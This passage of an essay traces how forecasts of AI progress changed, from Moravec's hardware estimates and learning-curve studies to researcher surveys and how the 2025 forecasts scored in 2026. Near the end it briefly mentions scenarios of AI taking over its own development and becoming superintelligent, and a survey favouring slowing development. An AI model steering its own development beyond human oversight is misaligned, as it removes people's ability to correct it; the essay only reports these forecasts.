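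Moravec replied that AI researchers could rarely afford such machines, and that the special ones they did get were hard to use. In 1992 he had tried to run a robot program on a computer with 4,096 small processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, only twice the power of his workstation. He also calculated what would happen if a field of 1,000 researchers shrank to ten, each with a $10 million supercomputer. They would have enough hardware in year 14 instead of year 20, but he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then.

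Hanson's second, more fundamental objection was that faster chips might not help with the problems many AI researchers had chosen, which seemed to depend on knowledge. Moravec's examples of progress came from chess and from recognising images, speech and handwriting, which these researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on fast computers. In the same commentary, Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in Poland, wrote that he thought speed was necessary but that intelligent machines also needed the right structure. His example was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had emphasised how many logical inferences its computers would make per second. Not much had come of it.

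Moravec answered that most human know-how is unconscious, so researchers could not capture it by studying conscious thought. He also thought researchers badly underrated the importance of scale. A mouse's brain is about 1,000 times smaller than a person's, and nobody expects a mouse to reason like a person. Yet he estimated that the computers used in AI research had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of 100 million.

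Large language models later gave evidence for Moravec's view about knowledge, because they learned from text much of what earlier researchers had tried to write down by hand. But Duch was right that structure matters, since the transformer used the same computing power much more effectively than recurrent networks did.

Anders Sandberg questioned Moravec's estimate for the brain, pointing out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. That would lower the requirement to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. But a different calculation, based on signals between groups of neurons, gave him 10 billion MIPS. The highest of these figures is 10,000 times the lowest. That gap is about 13 doublings, or 13 to 20 years at the two faster rates. Because computing power grew exponentially, Moravec could have made a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing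 power and still been only a decade or so out on the date.

Dan Clemmensen, a computer engineer, asked why the hardware had to be a general-purpose computer. Deep Blue had relied on special chips, and Clemmensen suggested adding cheap reprogrammable chips to an ordinary machine. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped and gave graphics hardware as an example. He added that "even there the advantage may be fleeting", but fourteen years later AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards.

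The last objection was about money. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but Moravec saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to make one artificial person when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. David Villa replied that for a little more money the machine might exceed human intelligence and help build cheaper successors. Moravec thought the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people believed it would pay off.

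That was true in 1998 but not after 2012, when companies began spending far more on training. Moravec's own article contains a good reason for this spending. He pointed out that a large computer could do the learning once, and its owner could then copy the result into any number of robots. A very expensive training run can therefore make sense if millions of people use the result.

### Kurzweil's early dates for speech

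Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had founded a speech recognition company in the 1980s, also based his forecasts on the falling price of computing. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictation and commonly use telephones that translate between languages. He also expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in about 2019. He thought this would take 20,000 trillion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure.

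By 2003 anyone could buy dictation software for a few tens of euros, and telephone systems that accepted a few spoken commands were becoming familiar. But *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners* (Moore, 2003) reported that machines still made about ten times as many errors as people. Nearly everyone still typed in 2009, and most people still did more than ten years later. Practical speech translation on phones became widely available only during the 2010s.

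Kurzweil did better with chess. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 2000, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Chess programs became stronger fairly predictably as they examined more positions, so faster chips directly improved their play. Extra computing power improved the accuracy of the 2000s speech recognisers much less. People also may not want to dictate, even if a computer can understand them.

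Kurzweil's dates for speech were therefore too early, while the dates speech researchers gave in 2009 were too late. He and Moravec were right to take cheaper computing seriously, but neither could calculate how much a particular program would improve with more computing power or data.

### Learning curves

A tool for part of that calculation already existed. A learning curve shows how a program's errors fall as it trains on more examples. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, used such curves at Bell Labs to decide which networks deserved a long training run. Their formulas were

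error on new examples = a + b / nᵅ

error on training examples = a − b / nᵅ

where n is the number of training examples, and a, b and α are constants for a particular program and task. Adding the two errors gives 2a, and subtracting one from the other gives 2b / nᵅ. A few short training runs are therefore enough to estimate all three constants.

Suppose a network trained on 1,000 examples gets 12 percent of new examples and 4 percent of its training examples wrong. With 4,000 training examples, the figures are 10 and 6 percent. They add up to 16 both times, so a is half that, or 8 percent. Quadrupling the data halves the gap between them from 8 points to 4, so α is ½. With a million training examples, the gap would be about a quarter of a point, and the network would get 8.1 percent of new examples wrong.

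The researchers tried this on an enlarged version of LeCun's digit reader. Training it on all 60,000 digits would take three weeks, so they first trained it on at most 12,000 and extended the curve. The curve predicted that the enlarged network would make fewer than half as many errors as the old one, and the result of the full training run was close to this. Jackel and Vapnik, who made the 1995 bets about big neural networks, worked on this study.

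Speech researchers had a simpler rule, based on Makhoul and Schwartz's tests, that four times as much data halved the errors. At that rate, a thousand times as much data would reduce errors by a factor of about 32, but the rule had not held on newspaper text.

### Why so few people extended the curves

At least two groups looked much further ahead. In 2001 Banko and Brill trained five programs to choose between easily confused words such as "their" and "there" (*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*). Earlier work on this task had used at most a million words of text, and they used a billion. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in data, and was still rising at a billion words. The worst program trained on 20 million words did better than the best program trained on one million.

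Most researchers had seen only the beginning of such curves. On an ordinary chart, accuracy seemed to level off before a million words, because going from 900,000 words to a million adds only 11 percent. The continued improvement became obvious only on a logarithmic scale, which gives each tenfold increase in data equal space.

Labelling was another obstacle. Choosing between "their" and "there" needs no labelling, because well-edited text already contains the right answer. But Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. They thought better tools might greatly reduce this, but researchers mostly kept using the data they already had. Papers at one workshop on very large collections used about as much training text on average in 2000 as in 1995.

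More data did not solve everything either. Banko and Brill examined the mistakes that one of their best-known programs still made after training on a billion words. More text might have fixed 57 percent of them, but 42 percent needed information that the program's hand-designed features left out. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, a 2002 reply, found that even a billion words were too few to reliably estimate how common some words were.

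In 2003, Moore extrapolated the error rates of speech recognisers to larger amounts of training speech. In one set of results he used, the word error rate fell from 20.7 percent with 33 hours of training speech to 18.0 percent with 123 hours, or about 4.7 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, getting close to zero would take around 800,000 hours. Across several sets of results, his estimates ranged from 600,000 to 10 million hours. He estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000.

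He concluded that more data would not be enough, and that speech recognition needed "a change in approach" that would alter the slope of the curve. This was good advice, but he could not predict from the curve what the new approach would be or when it would come. OpenAI did train a speech recogniser on 680,000 hours of recordings in 2022, but that recogniser was a deep network.

These learning curves did not show that a breakthrough was coming, mainly because each curve describes one program on one task. In the example above, no amount of data would get the network below an 8 percent error rate, but a larger network might have a much lower limit. Finding out required training larger networks, which few people could afford.

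The curves of different methods can also cross. Cortes and colleagues illustrated this with three programs, of which the best at 10,000 examples was no longer the best beyond 15,000. Banko and Brill found that a simple program that was among the best at a million words came last at a billion. Researchers who compared neural networks with support vector machines on the small datasets of the 1990s likewise risked favoring a method that would do worse with more data.

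## How did expectations change afterwards?

Expectations of AI rose in stages after the breakthrough. By about 2014, many AI researchers were more optimistic than they had been in 2009, and large companies were competing for the few people who understood deep networks. The date by which surveyed researchers expected human-level AI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then became much earlier after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even so, AI progressed faster in 2025 and 2026 than most forecasters expected.

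### From no urgency to "finally!"

In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The organisers modelled its meeting at Asilomar, California, on a 1975 meeting about the risks of experiments with recombinant DNA. Selman recalls in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, that the general feeling favoured careful study but without great urgency. Warnings about AI's risks came from outside the field, and people inside it found them too alarmist.

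Five years later, Selman saw a change of mood among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. The main reason he gives is that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". Researchers had spent decades writing programs that planned, searched and reasoned, assuming that some other system would supply these programs with information about their surroundings, but none could. Selman's example is Stanley, the robot car that won a desert race in 2005 and, in his view, drove "blind". Once programs could recognise what was in front of a camera, many of the older techniques became more useful.

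Selman also counted deep learning as evidence for Moravec's view that AI had mainly lacked hardware, and noted that people in the field had not predicted the advance. He still listed large unsolved problems. A person who reads that a ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows at once that "it" means the table, and Selman wasn't sure that machines would understand language that deeply. Large language models now answer such questions easily.

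These slides give one researcher's impression, and "a good fraction" is vague. The speech surveys are consistent with that impression, though, since the median predicted time to the milestones fell from 19 years in 2009 to 10 in 2015.

Companies reacted faster than most researchers. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed a company with three people and no products, and Google bought it in 2013 for a reported $44 million. That December Facebook hired LeCun to run a new AI laboratory, and a month later Google bought DeepMind. Selman wrote that commercial interest on this scale was new to the field. According to VentureBeat, worldwide funding for AI start-ups rose from $670 million in 2011 to $36 billion in 2020, an increase of about 56 percent a year, and then doubled in 2021.

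This spending is weak evidence of when anyone expected human-level AI, because slightly better photo search and speech recognition could easily be worth $44 million to Google.

Even Hinton sometimes underestimated how quickly neural networks would improve. He told VentureBeat in 2022 that he had expected them to need many more years to do well at translation, but they made great progress on it in 2014. In 2016 he made the opposite mistake, overestimating how soon AI would outperform radiologists.

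### Five surveys of AI researchers

Several groups asked researchers when machines would match or outperform people at most or all kinds of work. The last column gives the year by which the respondents, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance of this:

| Survey | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 170 people from four groups | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
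| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 machine-learning researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 machine-learning researchers | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Same as 2016 | 2047 |

Müller and Bostrom (2016) report the first of these in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They invited 549 people, and 170 (31 percent) replied. The largest group, 72 people, had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can. People who go to such conferences presumably think AGI is within reach, and this group's median answer was 2040. The median was 2050 among the 29 people who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

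Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most. Their respondents answered between late 2012 and mid-2013, just after AlexNet's win. About 40 percent picked neural networks, fewer than the 48 percent who picked cognitive science, and a third picked methods that nobody had yet discovered.

The early date given in 2012–2013 is probably due more to who answered, and to the wording, than to deep learning. In 2006, at a conference for AI's 50th anniversary, 41 percent of those who answered thought it would take more than 50 years for machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent answered "never". But "every aspect of human intelligence" is a much harder test than "most human professions", the wording used in 2012–2013. At a 2011 conference, before AlexNet, 35 people had already given a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

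The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 are easier to compare because they used the same question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the forecast date moved by only one year between the first two surveys, although transformers and GPT-3 both appeared in that time. It then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out.

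The 2023 sample was much larger and came from six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that this had much effect. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

In both surveys, respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry. Those dates moved earlier by an average of only one year, not 13, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Perhaps ChatGPT changed people's general impression of AI more than their view of any particular task.

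The 2019 survey fits the picture of little change before ChatGPT. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them. The group's combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. The sample is too small to show that they had become more pessimistic, but there is no sign of rising optimism. The main 2019 sample answered a reworded question, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of the data as not directly comparable with the other years.

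None of this shows how far the events of 2012 moved the date, because nobody had put the same question to similar researchers beforehand.

### Dates from the distance covered

The 2016 respondents also assessed progress in their own subfields, and 67 percent of those who answered thought it had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. Hanson had heard different answers when he began asking people in 2012, and even by 2017 only four of the nine who answered him on this point saw progress speeding up.

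AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turns such answers into dates with Hanson's formula, but uses each person's own time in the subfield instead of a fixed 20 years. Someone who has seen 20 percent of the distance to human level covered in five years gets 20 more years. AI Impacts took the median for different groups and counted from 2020:

| Whose answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
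|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield (8 people) | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38 people) | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107 people) | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, those who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years (69 people) | 24 | 2044 |

Experience makes the biggest difference. Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their subfield, and his figure is much closer to the 2016 veterans' than to the newcomers'.

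The formula produces such a gap even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a subfield covered 5 percent of the distance to human level in 15 slow years and then 10 percent in the next five, leaving 85 percent to go. A veteran of all 20 years has seen average progress of 0.75 percent a year, which gives about 113 more years. A newcomer who arrived for the last five has seen 2 percent a year, which gives about 42. Which estimate is closer depends on whether the faster pace continues or was a lucky spell. Newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen.

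The choice of subfield also matters. Hanson's experts included people working on knowledge representation and reasoning by analogy, which were missing from the 2016 survey. Respondents who judged machine learning as a whole implied a date for reaching human level 12 years earlier than those who judged a narrow part of it. That makes little sense, since the whole field can hardly reach human level before its parts do.

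### Tasks, occupations and other wordings

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers about occupations instead of tasks. This group expected machines to be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers by 2116, which is 69 years later than the answer for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. One possible reason is that the occupation group first had to think about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

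The format of the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given number of years. For the question on tasks, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the raw answers conflict. Researchers asked how long it would take to reach a 50 percent chance gave a median answer of 20 years, while others asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median answer of 30 percent.

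The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. If three researchers put the chance of full automation by some year at 1, 5 and 90 percent, the mean is 32 percent and the median is 5 percent. Grace and colleagues used the mean. Adamczewski used the median, though with very little confidence that it was better, and merged the questions on tasks and occupations, which gave 2073. The same survey can therefore support 2047, 2073 or 2116, and Adamczewski found that people quote 2047 far more often than 2116.

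The researchers also disagreed widely about each date, and a headline saying that experts expect human-level AI in 2047 leaves this out. By Adamczewski's calculation, a quarter of the researchers gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1 percent chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent. He would rather people quoted a range, with a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

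Forecasting organisations have had the same trouble. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey of experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the first results. In one question, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would choose each description when the time came. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress, and the institute at first reported this as a 23 percent chance that it would happen.

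*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post, explains the mistake with an election example. A forecast that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning. The institute corrected its report. The post also objects that even the "slow" scenario included household robots loading dishwashers, so respondents had no option for stagnation. One of the report's authors replied that respondents could still pick that scenario as the best match, and that some thought it had already happened.

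The discrepancy was far bigger in an earlier study by the institute. People put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent when asked for a percentage, but at 1 in 15 million when asked for odds and given examples such as the risk of being struck by lightning.

### A better ladder

Some people thought expectations had risen much too far. In November 2012, a month after AlexNet, Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, wrote in the New Yorker that Hinton had built "a better ladder", but that this wouldn't necessarily get anyone to the moon. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. He told VentureBeat that there had been little progress on reasoning, natural language or understanding cause and effect.

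Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accepted that 2012 had brought breakthroughs in labelling images but called any grander claim "all hype". Hinton and LeCun saw no barrier to further progress.

It is hard to argue that deep learning stopped improving at language and reasoning in 2022, when Marcus's article appeared. ChatGPT was released eight months later, and in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

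Marcus has a better case about the physical world, where he also thought AI was stuck. The best models of 2026 still miscount coffee mugs, and robots are far behind chatbots. He also wanted researchers to combine neural networks with older symbolic methods. Today's systems do something a little like this when they write a program to check a sum or submit a proof to a proof checker, although a neural network writes both the program and the proof.

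The argument has more than two sides. LeCun, for example, expected deep learning to keep progressing but didn't think that existing approaches would lead to human-level AI. He also said that others had underestimated how hard autonomous driving was. Driverless cars did take years longer than hoped, so the sceptics were right about some of the optimism of the 2010s.

### The forecasts of 2025, scored in 2026

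By 2025 forecasters knew about the surprises of 2012 and ChatGPT, but most of them still expected too little progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

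| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
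| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more bullish than most people, so the typical forecast on the first two lines was even further out.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem like the Millennium Prize problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI's solution came less than two years later. Members of the institute's panel did better in 2025, but they disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040 at about 81 percent, and another quarter put it at about 30 percent.

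In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given a Millennium-type solution a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

Todd explains two of his mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated what steady progress on a logarithmic scale looks like. On that scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is the same size as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, not 10 to 12. Language researchers around 2000 had made a similar mistake when they thought their learning curves were levelling off.

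Todd's scorecard calls for some caution because he chose which forecasts to discuss, and most of the misses concern test scores or revenue. Several misses may also share one cause, the faster pace since 2024, so they may not be independent. Forecasts about the wider economy did much better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

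Some expectations were also too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, described AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent, or far more capable than any person, during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75. Yet even they underestimated how much AI companies would earn. They expected the largest one to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but by Todd's count Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

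Forecasters had partly learned from 2012. They followed trends in computing power and test scores, which hardly anyone had done in the 1990s, but many still doubted that a recent burst of progress would continue.

### Where expectations stood in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

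Both dates assume that the milestone is reached this century, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Adjusted for that, the experts' figures imply a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, 50 percent by about 2057 and 60 percent by 2065. This is a rough estimate because it combines medians from separate questions. The milestone was also indirect, since panellists had to say when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed.

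Some of their short-range forecasts were nearly reached before the survey closed. For one question, the experts forecast the length of the longest software tasks that an AI model could complete 80 percent of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

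Other forecasters give much earlier dates. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows individual forecasters. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly moved their dates earlier, but in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

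People revised their expectations again that autumn, often in response to a METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Patel (2026), who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* why he changed his mind. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, and that much of AI research is work of this kind.

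Ege Erdil, who had earlier measured how much improvements in algorithms contributed to image recognition, expects progress to take longer. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 20 percent chance that AI would speed up its own development and overtake every human expert before 2029. His median for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put that chance above 50 percent and expected superintelligence in 2027. The two agreed that the difference was not huge and that even Erdil's 20 percent was high enough to need a serious plan.

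Researchers' sense of urgency has changed along with their predicted dates. The AAAI panel of 2009 saw no need for immediate action. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey from November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.
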